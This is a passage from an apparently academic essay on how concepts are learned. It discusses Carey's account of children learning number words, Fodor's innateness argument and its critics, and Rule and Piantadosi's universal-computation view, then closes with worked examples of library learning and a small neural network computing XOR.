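On Carey's account, a child gets from reciting to counting in the following way.

1. She memorises the count list and the routine of touching one thing per word. The words are placeholders. They have an order, but "one, two, three" means no more to her than "a, b, c" would.
2. Separately, she learns what "one" means by storing a model of a single thing, {i}, in long-term memory. The word applies to any collection that she can match with the model, one thing to one thing. She stores {j, k} for "two" and similar models for "three" and "four".
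3. She notices a coincidence. When she counts three things, the word she stops at is also the word for a collection of three.
4. She lines up the two structures. Going one step along the list corresponds to adding one thing to a collection.
5. She concludes that this holds for the rest of her list. If counting a collection ends at some word, then counting it again with one more thing added will end at the next word.

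The child's word "five" now stands for exactly five things, and "seven" for exactly seven. Carey considers SEVEN a new primitive concept. The child did not define it in terms of her older concepts, and it gets its meaning partly from its place in the list.

Most of Carey's bootstrapping is not hypothesis testing. The child memorises the number words in order, as she might memorise a phone number. In the last step she guesses that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it, and Carey says she checks this guess against later experience. She can make the guess without already having the concept SEVEN, so her learning is not circular in the way Fodor describes.

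Someone who wants to defend Fodor could still point out that SEVEN seems to have a definition:

SEVEN = ONE MORE THAN (ONE MORE THAN (ONE MORE THAN (ONE MORE THAN THREE))).

If a child already had the concepts THREE and ONE MORE THAN, and could apply ONE MORE THAN repeatedly, she could express SEVEN from the start. The case against Fodor therefore depends on whether a three-year-old has the concept ONE MORE THAN. If she only adds another mental stand-in when another cracker appears, she has a habit that fits the rule but not a concept she can use to build SEVEN. Carey thinks this is the child's situation. On that view, the important step is when a rule that existed only in how her mind worked becomes something she can express in words.

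### Numbers that loop back

In 2006 the psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected that a child's evidence does not tell her that she is learning the natural numbers. It fits other systems too, including ones that loop back to the beginning, as the hours do on a clock. Suppose that a child knows ten number words. She might conclude that a collection of n things takes the word in position

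((n − 1) mod 10) + 1,

where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by ten. A collection of ten then takes "ten", but a collection of eleven takes "one" again and a collection of twelve takes "two". As long as the child only counts collections of up to ten things, this rule and the ordinary one agree.

On Carey's account, the child has a reason to reject this rule, because she has already learned that "one" applies only to collections that match {i}, and eleven things do not. But she could avoid the problem by taking "ten" to mean ten or more, and nothing she has seen rules that out.

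Both alternatives break the rules that define the natural numbers. Every natural number has a next number, no two have the same next number, and no number comes before one. In the looping system, one comes after ten. In the other system, "ten or more" comes after both nine and itself. A child who knew these rules could rule out both alternatives, but then she would already have the concept whose origin Carey is trying to explain.

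In reply, Carey no longer says that four-year-olds gain their first representations of the integers. She now says that a child who has worked out a list of about ten number words has exact meanings for only those words, and no general concept of an integer. Rips and his colleagues therefore have a good objection to the claim that learning to count gives a child the infinite series of natural numbers, but a weaker one to the claim that it gives her the concept SEVEN.

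The general problem of induction remains. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated it with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so evidence alone does not explain why people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. Carey says that explaining such preferences is "everybody's problem". Fodor's hypothesis testers would also need a reason to prefer green to grue.

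Her most striking evidence about what limits such guesses comes from Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg had trained for over thirty years. Alex could use "one" to "six" both for collections and for plastic numerals. Pepperberg taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8 without connecting them to any quantity, then taught him that 7 is a bigger number than 6, and 8 bigger than 7. The first time someone showed him seven treats and asked how many there were, he answered "seven". In another test, he saw three collections of six to ten blocks and had to pick the one with seven, or the one with eight. He was right 11 times out of 12, when guessing would have given about four.

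From what Alex had learned, "seven" could have meant any number above six. Carey calls his conclusion that it meant exactly seven unwarranted but sensible, because successive numerals he already knew differed by one. Alex is a good example of a learner who extends number words correctly without feedback. But the study is weaker evidence that he gained an exact concept of seven, because he is a single bird and Carey does not know which of his nonverbal abilities he relied on.

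### When children learn that numbers never end

Studies since 2004 do not support the claim that children, when they come to understand counting, also conclude that the numbers continue "with no upper bound". Some researchers used to describe the change this way, including Marc Hauser and Elizabeth Spelke in a 2004 passage quoted in *Evolutionary Foundations of Mathematics* (2011).

In 2008, Barbara Sarnecka and Carey tested whether children knew something more modest, that adding one object means moving to the next number word. In one task, a child hears that there are five toys in a box, sees the experimenter add one, and has to say whether there are now six or seven. Only children who understood the cardinal principle showed that they knew this. But a child could know it about small numbers without knowing it about every number.

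In 2017, Pierina Cheung and two colleagues tested whether 100 children aged four to seven could work out the next number for every number they could count to, and whether they knew that all numbers have a successor. Most children did not pass either test until they were about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they had learned to count collections accurately. So children cannot learn to count by grasping that every number has a successor, though learning to count may help them grasp it.

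The rules for naming numbers probably also help. *Understanding the Countably Infinite* (2023) reports that researchers disagree about the order in which children master number concepts, and cites evidence that understanding the successor function depends on learning how one's language names numbers. This could answer the looping problem, because a child who notices that "thirty-one" follows "thirty" just as "twenty-one" followed "twenty" has some reason to think the list continues without starting again.

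The new evidence weakens the original version of Carey's account but fits her narrower one, in which counting is only one of several steps. About six months after they understand counting, children connect the words to their approximate sense of number. Soon afterwards, according to Carey, they form a general concept of NUMBER and conclude that there is no highest number. But counting starts at one, so zero does not come after any word in the count list, and *Nothing from Something* suggests that zero may be an especially hard concept to learn.

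### Translation, recombination and a vague analogy

Rips and Hespos (2011), in *Rebooting the bootstrap argument*, ask why bootstrapping does not provide a way to translate between the old concepts and the new ones. If a definite process leads from one system to the other, it seems we could use that process to express each new concept in the old terms. They also ask how Carey can tell a change in what a child means from a change in what the child believes.

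Carey answers the question about translation by distinguishing translating from building a language. To translate "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy", a person needs English words that already have the right meaning. A child who cannot yet understand "seven" has no such words, and bootstrapping gives her some. Carey is right about translation, but Fodor's argument does not require the child to have a ready-made word for seven. It requires only that she have the parts to make one, so the dispute is again about which parts she has.

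The question about belief is easier to answer for number words. A "two"-knower who is asked for five toys gives eight because she doesn't yet use "five" for an exact number, not because she is mistaken about how many she has given. Carey's other examples are harder. Many children say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. They might have a false belief about weight, or a different concept that is closer to how heavy a thing feels in the hand. Carey argues for a different concept, because children's answers to many questions about weight, density and matter fit together and later change together.

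Spelke has doubts about Carey's whole account and suggests that language and symbols could help children in other ways. The title of her commentary, *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, points to the alternative that children combine what they already have. In the version Carey discusses, the approximate number system supplies a sense of size, the object-tracking system supplies a sense of adding individuals, and the child combines the two without a count list. If Spelke is right, exact numbers would be a new combination, and Fodor's 1975 conclusion would still stand.

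Carey replies that the combination would not explain how children learn what number words mean, and that people without counting words or tallies do not seem to make it. The Pirahã support her second point, since they have both innate systems but apparently no exact large numbers. However, their case shows only that the combination does not happen by itself. Spelke could reply that words prompt people to combine the systems without supplying any new material. It is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish the two accounts, since on both, children with number words succeed and people without them don't.

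The philosopher Jacob Beck raises a different problem. Much of Carey's account rests on an analogy between the list of words and a series of collections, and she does not specify in detail how the child arrives at it. The child could draw a different analogy, in which later words go with larger collections but not with exactly one more thing each time. Beck discussed the problem in a 2017 paper that defends bootstrapping, so he considers it a gap in the account and not a refutation.

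In *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, Pierre Jacob raises the related question of how the placeholders can get an interpretation if the result is supposed to be entirely new. If the child interprets them with concepts she already has, nothing is new, but if she does not, it is unclear what gives them a meaning.

Beck's solution is that a child's use of a symbol can give it a meaning she did not have in mind beforehand. When she counts, she says the words in a fixed order, touches each thing once, and stops when there are none left. If she does this correctly, she will stop at "seven" only when there are seven things, even if she does not represent that fact. On Fodor's own theory of content, this is enough to make the symbol about seven. Groups of seven reliably cause her to use it, and when she miscounts eight things as seven, that mistake depends on her usual success with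 groups of seven. Counting is what Laurence and Margolis call a sustaining mechanism.

Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, similarly answers that parts of the idea of a successor are implicit in simple counting and limit how the child can interpret the placeholders. This seems to remove the circularity, but it does not explain why a child settles on "exactly one more" and not just "more", so Beck's complaint about missing detail is still fair. A complete theory would have to specify what a child notices, and when, precisely enough to predict which children will get stuck.

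### A model in which every answer is available from the start

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, specified bootstrapping in detail as a computer model. Their learner begins with fifteen primitives. These include tests for whether a collection has one member, two members and so on up to a small number, ways of removing members from a collection, logical operations such as IF, and the order of the count list. It also has recursion, which lets a rule refer to itself.

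The learner sees collections of one to ten things, each with the right number word. Small numbers appear much more often than large ones, as they do in parents' speech. It tries out rules made from the primitives and revises its confidence in them by Bayes' rule, preferring shorter rules and paying an extra cost for recursion. It considers more than 11,000 rules and settles on one like this:

count(S) = "one", if S has a single member;
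count(S) = next(count(S with one member removed)), otherwise.

Given a set of a ball, a block and a cup, the rule removes the ball because the set has more than one member. Two are left, so it removes the block. Only the cup is left, and the answer for the cup is "one". The answer for the block and the cup is then the next word, "two", and the answer for all three is the word after that, "three".

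Before finding this rule, the model passes through stages like those of children. It learns "one", then "two", then "three", and in some versions "four", and then the rest of the ten words at once. Piantadosi and colleagues explain this last step as statistical inference over a powerful enough set of representations.

Fodor's point, in its 1975 form, holds for the model. The learner could express the counting rule before it saw any data, and the data only raised its confidence in that rule. Carey says the model satisfies both of the premises she rejects, that all learning tests hypotheses and that new concepts are combinations of old ones. But accepting Fodor's point here doesn't require supposing that SEVEN is innate, since the model's primitives include nothing larger than a very small number. The model also shows that a sudden leap in what a learner can do is not by itself evidence of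 a leap in what it can express, so Carey's observations of children in the give-a-number task are compatible with both views.

Carey has other reasons to think that children do not learn this way. Nobody has shown that three-year-olds have recursion and the other logical tools in a form they can use to build rules. In the model, knowing "one" plays no part in learning "two" or the counting rule, whereas on her account the early words are the foundation for everything else. She also cites an objection by Rips and colleagues that the model does not explain why the learner considers only fifteen primitives. The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of primitives. There are 759,375 sequences of five symbols drawn from fifteen, and almost a trillion drawn from 250, which is about the number of words Alex had.

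The argument from numbers is not decisive, because a learner may try a few rules at a time and never go through the whole set, as in Ullman's model of the child with magnets. Alex is a bigger problem for the model of number learning, which needs an ordered count list and examples of collections paired with number words. He never learned a count list, and nobody showed him collections of seven with the word "seven".

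### Possessed or manifest

The philosopher Georges Rey accepts most of what Carey says about children but denies that it bears on Fodor's argument. In *Innate and Learned* (2014), he argues that analogies and bootstrapping can produce new thinking only if the learner can already express the result. He distinguishes possessing a concept, which means having the potential to use it, from manifesting it, which means being able to use it now. According to Rey, a two-year-old possesses SEVEN but does not manifest it until learning to count. Rey calls this change learning, so he thinks concepts can be both innate and learned.

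Carey replies that possession in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty", because anyone who comes to use a concept had the potential to use it. Even someone who thinks that babies start with nothing but sensations would have to agree that they possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY in this sense. Likewise, a young indigo bunting would possess a representation of north for every star that a planetarium could put at the centre of its sky, though its head contains only a mechanism that would produce one of these representations.

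Rey can avoid this reply by narrowing "possession" to cover only the concepts a child could define using the primitives and logical tools she was born with. His claim is then no longer empty, since it could turn out to be false of SEVEN, but he can no longer take it for granted. Carey points out that it depends on which primitives and logic children start with. She thinks that a newborn's logic is mostly implicit, but admits that she does not know. She says she would withdraw her claim that counting increases expressive power if research showed that infants have enough logic to express arithmetic. She would still claim to have described how children become able to use numbers.

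It might seem that very little logic would be enough. The philosopher Gottlob Frege derived arithmetic from logic together with a principle about matching, now called Hume's principle:

#F = #G if and only if the Fs and the Gs match one to one.

Here #F means the number of Fs. For example, there are as many forks as plates if they can be paired one to one with no forks or plates left over. Infants can compare small collections this way, so perhaps they have what Frege needed.

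*The Pirahã and the cognitive gap in Frege's theorem* (2026) describes what they would still be missing. The Pirahã can match one collection with another, which is the right-hand side of the principle, although they have no list of numbers in which each has a successor. The left-hand side refers to numbers themselves, and on this account number words, once people have them, play the role of the symbol #. The paper leaves open whether children need a count list to get that far. If its account is right, someone could match collections all her life without being able to think about the number seven. That is some evidence for Carey's view, though it does not show that people who match collections lack the means to construct #.

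It is still unclear whether learning to count refutes Fodor's 1975 conclusion, because nobody knows exactly what a two-year-old could express in principle. Learning to count does show that people learn to use concepts they could not use before, and that this learning involves evidence and not just a trigger. Whether the concepts are new depends on whether "new" means newly possessed or newly manifest. A later section treats possession as a matter of degree.

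Adopting a goal requires manifest concepts, because an agent has to represent the goal, and the potential to represent it is not enough. A "two"-knower who possesses SEVEN in Rey's sense still cannot set out to collect seven shells. So even if Rey is right about concepts, a child who learns to count can adopt goals that she could not adopt a year earlier.

### Aiming at seven and aiming at checkmate

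Suppose a child wants to put exactly seven shells in a row. Her goal-achievement function could be

R(s) = 1 if counting the shells in state s ends at "seven", and 0 otherwise.

Before she understood counting, she might have wanted a row of about that size. But with the illustrative precision used above, she could tell seven shells from eight only about 68% of the time, so she would often have stopped too early or too late. She could also have wanted one shell for each person at the table. If there were seven people, she would have ended up with seven shells by matching shells to people, without thinking about seven.

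Counting lets the child set a goal that does not depend on having another collection to match. She can aim for seven shells today and seven throws tomorrow and know that the two have something in common. The girl throwing a ball into a bin needed the same ability when she decided to try for ten points. If Carey is right that SEVEN is a new primitive, the child's goal could not have been a combination of the concepts she had at two. If the child already had ONE MORE THAN in a usable form, the goal was a new combination of existing concepts, but a three-year-old who had never counted still could not have pursued it.

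Learning that numbers go on without end also changes which goals a child can set. A child with ten number words can set ten goals of the form "count to N". Once she understands how to find the next number after any number, there is no limit to how many she can set. She may also stop wanting to reach the biggest number, because she knows there isn't one.

A beginner at chess goes through a similar process. Her teacher tells her that the aim of the game is checkmate, and she may decide to aim for it before she knows what it is. At this point "checkmate" is a placeholder. She knows that it ends the game and that she wants it to happen to her opponent, and she has to rely on her teacher to tell her when it has. She then learns how the pieces move, what it is for a king to be under attack, and that a player may not leave her own king under attack. Now she can write the goal-achievement function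 herself:

R(s) = 1 if, in s, it is the opponent's turn, her king is under attack and she has no legal move, and 0 otherwise.

A beginner who only partly understands checkmate may leave out the requirement that the king be under attack. She will then count stalemate, where a player has no legal move but the king is not under attack, as a win.

Many chess terms depend on one another, as the words in the count list do. A king is the piece that a player must keep out of attack, and a legal move is partly one that keeps the king safe. But someone who already has PIECE, SQUARE, MOVE and TURN could work out all the terms from the rules without any new primitive. Fodor could therefore say that CHECKMATE was within her expressive power before she saw a chessboard. Still, until she learned the rules, she could have aimed at checkmate only by asking someone else whether she had got there. Once she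 knows the rules, she can also set herself goals that her teacher never mentioned, such as giving checkmate with a pawn.

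## If a mind can already compute anything, what could it gain?

The chess beginner had all the parts of CHECKMATE before she learned the rules, so learning them did not expand what she could in principle represent. Rule and Piantadosi think the same is true of every concept anyone learns, because a human mind can already express every possible concept. They agree with Fodor that learning never adds to the mind's expressive power, but they deny that this makes concept learning impossible, and they give a different account of what a learner gains.

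### Minds as universal computers

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal. If you write a description of any other machine on a universal machine's tape, it will do whatever that other machine would have done. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most mathematicians accept, for any step-by-step calculation there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. If so, nothing can calculate more than a universal machine with enough tape and time.

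A system can be universal and still be very simple. Some universal machines have fewer than two dozen rules. Combinatory logic, one of Rule and Piantadosi's examples, has only two basic symbols, S and K. Writing one symbol after another means applying the first to the second, and the rules are

K x y = x,
S x y z = x z (y z).

So K takes two things and returns the first. Neither symbol is about truth or falsehood, but we can use K as TRUE and the combination S K as FALSE, because

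S K x y = K y (x y) = y,

which means that S K takes two things and returns the second. We can then define

NOT b = b FALSE TRUE.

If b is TRUE, it picks the first item, FALSE, and if b is FALSE, it picks the second, TRUE. Programmers can build arithmetic, a chess program and any other program a computer can run in the same way.

Rule and Piantadosi think people are universal too, for two main reasons. Turing modelled his machine on a human "computer", which in 1936 meant a person who calculated with pencil and paper. People also learn universal systems, such as programming languages, and can work out how those systems will behave. Rule and Piantadosi then assume that the mind is a computation, which makes every concept a computation as well. On that assumption, a universal mind can express every concept, so it makes no sense to ask how learning could increase its expressive power.

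The comparison with Turing's human computer is weaker evidence that minds are universal than it looks, because that person had paper. A clerk who follows two dozen rules with an endless supply of paper forms a universal system together with the paper, even if she has no idea what the marks mean, so her success does not show that the symbols she thinks in are universal. Rule and Piantadosi reply that people can also design and analyse new procedures of apparently any kind. This is much better evidence, though not proof. Fodor could not object that nobody has unlimited memory, because he deliberately framed his argument in terms of minds without such limits.

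If people are universal, Fodor's 1975 conclusion is true but loses most of its interest. It seemed to matter because a mind with fixed expressive power would need a stock of innate concepts from which to build the others. A universal mind could instead start with something as simple as the combinators S and K, which are not concepts. CARBURETOR would be within its expressive power from birth, but nobody would want to call it innate for that reason.

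Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered a similar puzzle about machines. A machine's rules completely describe how it will react to anything that might happen to it, so it is hard to see how they could ever change. Turing answered that the rules that change during learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and are valid only for a time. For example, the dax learner always updates its confidence by Bayes' rule, but the way it sorts blocks changes with each example. This kind of learning is compatible with everything in Fodor's 1975 argument.

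### What a universal mind could still lack

A universal computer can calculate anything that is calculable from its input, but it cannot recover information that the input does not contain. The robot that registers only size and colour describes a small red ball and a small red cube in the same way, so no program could determine which of them is in the box. An engineer could give the robot a computation for roundness by installing a program that recognises round things from a list of points on their surface, but the robot's sensors would never supply such a list. The robot still could not tell whether it had achieved the goal of putting something round in the box, and a touch sensor would help it more than any amount of computing power.

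Fodor could also deny that a concept is only a computation. K means TRUE in the example above only because of how NOT and the rest of the system use it, and perhaps logical concepts need nothing more. But on his causal theory of content, a string of Ss and Ks that calculated exactly what someone's DOG calculates would not be about dogs unless dogs caused her to use it. Rule and Piantadosi say that their argument doesn't depend on any theory of content, but it seems to depend at least on the assumption that having the right computation is enough for having the concept. If Fodor's theory is correct, even a universal mind gains something when it first connects a symbol with dogs, as the girl did with ZEBRA.

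### Parts that are not concepts

Fodor's 1981 argument relies on the premise that most single-word concepts have no parts. Rule and Piantadosi agree that very few of them have definitions, but they think concepts can have parts of another kind. A text file consists of bits, but not usually of smaller files. Concepts may likewise consist of simpler computations that are not themselves concepts. This would explain why Fodor could not define "paint". The parts of PAINT would be computations that have no names in English, so any English definition would leave something out.

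Rule and Piantadosi also argue that every concept must have internal structure, since otherwise the mind could not tell DOG from CAT. If only a label or a place in memory distinguishes the two, they say, then the label or place is part of the structure. This does not seem to follow, because S and K in combinatory logic have no parts, and they differ because the rules treat them differently. A mind could distinguish DOG from CAT in the same way.

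Rule and Piantadosi are more convincing when they say that anything computable can be *described* as a combination of simpler parts. But being able to write out DACHSHUND using the combinators S and K is not evidence that people's brains build it from anything similar. They accept that we don't yet know which primitives people have. They have therefore shown that the failure of definitions is poor evidence that concepts lack parts, but not that Fodor's premise is false. They also concede that his 2008 argument applies to complex concepts too, so showing that concepts have parts would not answer it.

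### Five symbols at a time

Real people have limited memory and time, but they can get around these limits by naming groups of symbols, which psychologists call chunking. The agent that had to store LIFT as a single symbol before it could aim to lift both the ball and the block did the same. A mind that can combine at most five symbols can express a six-symbol thought by naming two groups of three. Fodor granted in 1975 that learning a natural language might help people in a similar way, but he thought practical limits were theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi think this was a mistake, since the question is whether actual people learn concepts.

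How much chunking helps depends on which groups the mind names. Imagine a mind whose thoughts are strings of the digits 0 and 1. It cannot think any of the 64 strings of six digits because they are too long. It then names the string 011 "A" and the string 101 "B", so it can write 001100 as 0A00, which has four symbols. This shortening lets it think the 43 six-digit strings that contain 011 or 101, but it still cannot think the other 21, such as 000000.

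The girl's game can serve as an example of a goal. Written as a short program, it is

AT-LEAST(TEN, COUNT(AND(ON(ME, RUG), IN(BALL, BIN)))),

which is satisfied when there have been at least ten throws in which she was on the rug and the ball went into the bin. The program has ten symbols. To fit it into a mind with a limit of five, she can define

FROM-RUG = ON(ME, RUG),
IN-BIN = IN(BALL, BIN),
HIT = AND(FROM-RUG, IN-BIN).

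With only the first two names, the program would still have six symbols. With all three it becomes

AT-LEAST(TEN, COUNT(HIT)),

which has four. No single step takes her from parts to game, and she needs the earlier names to make the later one. Once she has HIT, she can also aim for twenty hits, or for more hits than her brother, without thinking about rugs and bins.

### Programs that build their own vocabulary

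Computer scientists call a similar process library learning. An early and influential example is DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It writes short programs to solve tasks, such as editing text or drawing figures, and collects useful pieces of them in a library. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives its criterion for a good library, which is to make the following sum as small as possible:

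L(library) + Σ L(program i, given the library).

Here L is the length of a description, and the sum covers all the programs written so far. In the girl's case, defining IN-BIN takes three symbols and saves two each time she uses it. If she plays only one game with a bin, the definition adds more symbols than it saves. With two such games she needs 3 + 2 = 5 symbols instead of 6, so the definition is worth having (ignoring the small added length from a larger vocabulary).

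DreamCoder alternates between a waking phase and sleeping phases. In the waking phase, it looks for solutions to tasks using its current library. In one sleeping phase, it finds pieces that its solutions share and adds them to the library. In another, as *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) explains, it trains a neural network on tasks it has solved and on "dreams", new tasks it makes by randomly combining functions from the library. So as the library grows, the problems DreamCoder creates for itself also change.

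Later systems have extended the idea. *VeriBase* (2026) mentions Stitch, which finds shared pieces more efficiently, and LILO, which combines Stitch with a large language model and automatically documents what it stores. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver keep libraries of proven lemmas to use in later proofs. All of these systems start from solutions or proofs that a system has already found. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead looks directly for a language in which every problem in a set has some solution.

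There is good evidence that people also learn by reusing what they have built. In one series of experiments, participants watched cartoon eggs bump into sticks made of segments, and tried to work out how the stripes and spots on an egg affected the length of a stick. The correct rule was

new length = stripes × old length − spots.

One group saw three examples in which only the stripes varied, then three that also involved spots. Another group saw the two halves in the opposite order. Both groups ended with the same evidence and could scroll back through all of it, but about 38% of the first group stated the rule, compared with 6% of the second. Most people who worked out in the first half that stripes multiply the length went on to find the whole rule. In the second group, 89% began with complicated guesses, and about half of these people kept their guesses or made them more elaborate.

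These results are hard to explain if people simply choose the best rule they can express, because the order of the examples would then not matter. They make sense if people build the second idea out of the first. *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*, which presents a computer model of this kind of learning, says that it can both help and hinder people, as it did the second group. DreamCoder is only a rough model of people, though. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) reports that this kind of library learning explains some of the ways people reuse abstractions, but that researchers had to add other biases, such as a preference for efficient movements, to match what people did.

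None of this shows that anyone gained a new primitive, because the participants could all multiply and subtract before the experiment. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, likewise argue that DreamCoder and the earlier model of children learning to count do not answer the deepest nativist objections, because both have built-in access to everything they need to express what they eventually learn. In their version of bootstrapping, the child invents a new system of number symbols. Their program does not start out using this system, but finds it by searching 75 candidate languages of thought that the researchers specified in advance, so it faces the fixed-set problem too.

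### How much of *The Hobbit* is in a word processor?

Rule and Piantadosi think that the trouble lies in asking whether a mind has a concept or not, as if there were nothing in between. They propose measuring how much of the concept it has:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

T(c) is the total number of bits of information needed to specify the concept c. One measure is the length of the shortest program that produces c. R(c) is the number of bits that a particular learner still has to take in from its environment to represent c. The difference must come from the learner. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to someone who picks four avocados and ends up with ten, and so must have had six already.

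They explain the measure with a series of word processors. J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Hobbit* has about 489,000 characters, and they estimate that it takes about 587,000 bits to specify the text, allowing for regularities in English. A user can type the book into any word processor, so all of them have the same expressive power. But some also have buttons that insert parts of the text. With an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user has to supply only the right order, and there are 19! (about 1.2 × 10^17) possible orders. Choosing one of them takes

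log₂(19!) ≈ 57 bits.

Rule and Piantadosi say that with a button for each of about 4,850 sentences, the user has to supply 36,316 bits, so the program possesses 94% of the book. This seems to be a slip, because 36,316 is the natural logarithm of 4,850! and bits require the base-2 logarithm. The figure in bits is about 52,393, which lowers the program's share to 91% but doesn't affect their argument.

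| Word processor | Bits the user must supply, R | Bits possessed, T − R | Share possessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0 | about 0% |
| One button per sentence | 52,393 | 534,607 | 91% |
| One button per chapter | 57 | 586,943 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost 587,000 | almost 100% |

An ordinary word processor doesn't seem to possess *The Hobbit* just because someone could type the book on it, but one with a button that produces the whole text seems to. The measure fits both judgements. It also gives sensible results for some concepts, such as CARBURETOR. A person who has never heard of engines has to learn about as much as the concept contains, so her degree of possession is close to zero. When someone is thinking about carburetors, R is zero and she possesses the concept completely. R can also be larger than T, in which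 case Rule and Piantadosi call the concept "anti-possessed". They suggest, for example, that people's ordinary ideas about space and time may make relativity harder to learn than its content alone would imply.

The same calculation works for the girl's game, if we choose a language to write it in. Suppose that she has 32 symbols and is equally likely to use any of them. Each symbol then takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits to specify, and her ten-symbol program takes 50. At first T and R are both 50 bits, so she does not possess the game to any degree. After she has named FROM-RUG, IN-BIN and HIT, she has 35 symbols and needs only four of them, so

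R = 4 × log₂ 35 ≈ 20.5 bits,
T − R ≈ 29.5 bits.

This makes it much easier for her to come up with the game. If she put symbols together at random, she would produce the original program about once in 1.1 quadrillion attempts, but the shorter one about once in 1.5 million.

The measure is less helpful for deciding whether she *invented* the game. Rule and Piantadosi use "environment" to mean anything outside the mechanism that selects concepts, including the learner's own memory and imagination. So R is 20.5 bits whether her brother explains the game to her or she makes it up while looking around the room.

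### Does this answer Fodor?

Rule and Piantadosi first posted their paper in May 2025, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it yet. Fodor himself would probably have said that they had changed the subject, since he distinguished gaining a concept from changing one's beliefs. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the two cannot be separated so neatly. If a learner gives a hypothesis h the probability P(h), it takes

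−log₂ P(h)

bits to pick h out from the alternatives. In the dax lesson, the learner's confidence in SMALL OR RED doubled with each block until it reached 1, so R fell from 4 bits to 3, 2, 1 and 0. By this measure, each block gave the learner another bit of SMALL OR RED, and what Fodor called a mere change of belief was a step in acquiring the concept.

This has a strange consequence for the rules that turned out to be wrong. When the experimenter showed a small blue block and called it a dax, the probability that "dax" means SMALL AND RED fell to zero. R for SMALL AND RED therefore became infinite, as though the learner could never think about small red things again. But it obviously still could, and had only learned something about the word "dax". Rule and Piantadosi could answer that the relevant probability is how likely the learner is to *think of* a concept, not how likely the concept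 is to be what a word means. That seems a better measure, but it requires the distinction Fodor wanted to keep, between having a concept and believing something about it.

R also covers the yes-or-no question of whether a mechanism can reach a concept at all. Rule and Piantadosi say that R is infinite when no amount of information would be enough, as with the indigo bunting's star-finding mechanism and the concept CARBURETOR. Fodor's 1975 question was in effect whether learning can make an infinite R finite. In a universal mind it can't, because R is never infinite there, but it can make a finite R smaller. Rey would say that such a learner always possessed the concept and has come closer to manifesting it, and Rule and Piantadosi accept that their view has something in common with his.

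A measure of how close she has come seems useful, because "could in principle think of it" covers both a thought she has every day and one that would take her a quadrillion attempts. The measure also makes Deigan's reply to the 2008 argument a matter of degree. Someone who thinks of GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by luck would be unlikely to find it again, so once the thought has passed she possesses the concept much less firmly than she will after a hundred examples.

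T has problems of its own, because it depends on the language we use to describe the concept. With SMALL, RED, AND, OR and NOT, the rule "small or red but not both" takes eight symbols, about 18.6 bits if all five are equally likely. If the language also has a symbol for "one or the other but not both", the same rule takes three symbols, about 7.8 bits. A weaker language may be unable to express a concept at all. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes a language that can express only what fits in a single logical rule, so the learner's hypothesis space contains nothing else.

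Rule and Piantadosi reply that T is still fairly objective. A theorem shows that, for any two universal languages, the lengths of a thing's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the thing is. That number hardly matters for a very long description, but it can be large. If a universal language had a built-in symbol for the entire text of *The Hobbit*, translating from it could take more than half a million bits. The number can easily exceed the length of a small concept or a short game, and most of the goals in a bedroom are short.

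Suppose that another child comes from a family that loves basketball and has always had HIT as a basic symbol. In her language of 33 symbols, the girl's game takes about 20.2 bits. If we use that figure for T, the girl who has not yet named anything possesses about −30 bits of her own game. If we use her own language, she possesses 0. But whichever language we choose for T, she gains the same amount by naming its parts, because T cancels when we subtract her degree of possession before from her degree of possession afterwards:

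(T − 20.5) − (T − 50) = 29.5 bits.

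## Do neural networks learn representations they did not have?

Unlike the girl who named the parts of her game by building new symbols out of old ones, a neural network starts with hardly any symbols. It consists of simple units that add up the numbers they receive, connected by weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers usually start with random weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. During training, the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, come to respond to features of the input that nobody specified. This suggests a reply to Fodor, since a network seems to gain representations without starting from hypotheses that contain them.

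Rule and Piantadosi write that the other side would answer that a network's design determines which weights it has and what values they can take. On this view, training only moves the network from one setting to another, much as the labelled blocks only shifted the dax learner's confidence among sixteen rules. We can check this by hand in a network with one hidden unit.

### A unit that comes to detect small red blocks

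Suppose that a dax is anything small or red but not both. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, short for "exclusive or". Let x₁ be 1 for a small block and 0 for a large one, and let x₂ be 1 for a red block and 0 for any other. The network should output 1 for a dax and 0 otherwise. Without hidden units, all it can compute is a weighted sum,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + c.

With any such sum, the outputs for a small red block and a large blue block add up to a₁ + a₂ + 2c, and so do the outputs for a small blue block and a large red one. But the right answers add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so no choice of weights works.

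Now add a hidden unit h, which gives 0 whenever its own sum is negative:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b),
output = x₁ + x₂ − 2h.

To keep the arithmetic short, training will change only w₁, w₂ and b, which start at 0.3, 0 and 0.1. Each step computes the loss, half the sum of the squared errors on the four blocks. It then changes each number by −0.025 times the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

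| Block | Right answer | h before | Output before | h after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large and blue | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| small and blue | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| large and red | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| small and red | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |

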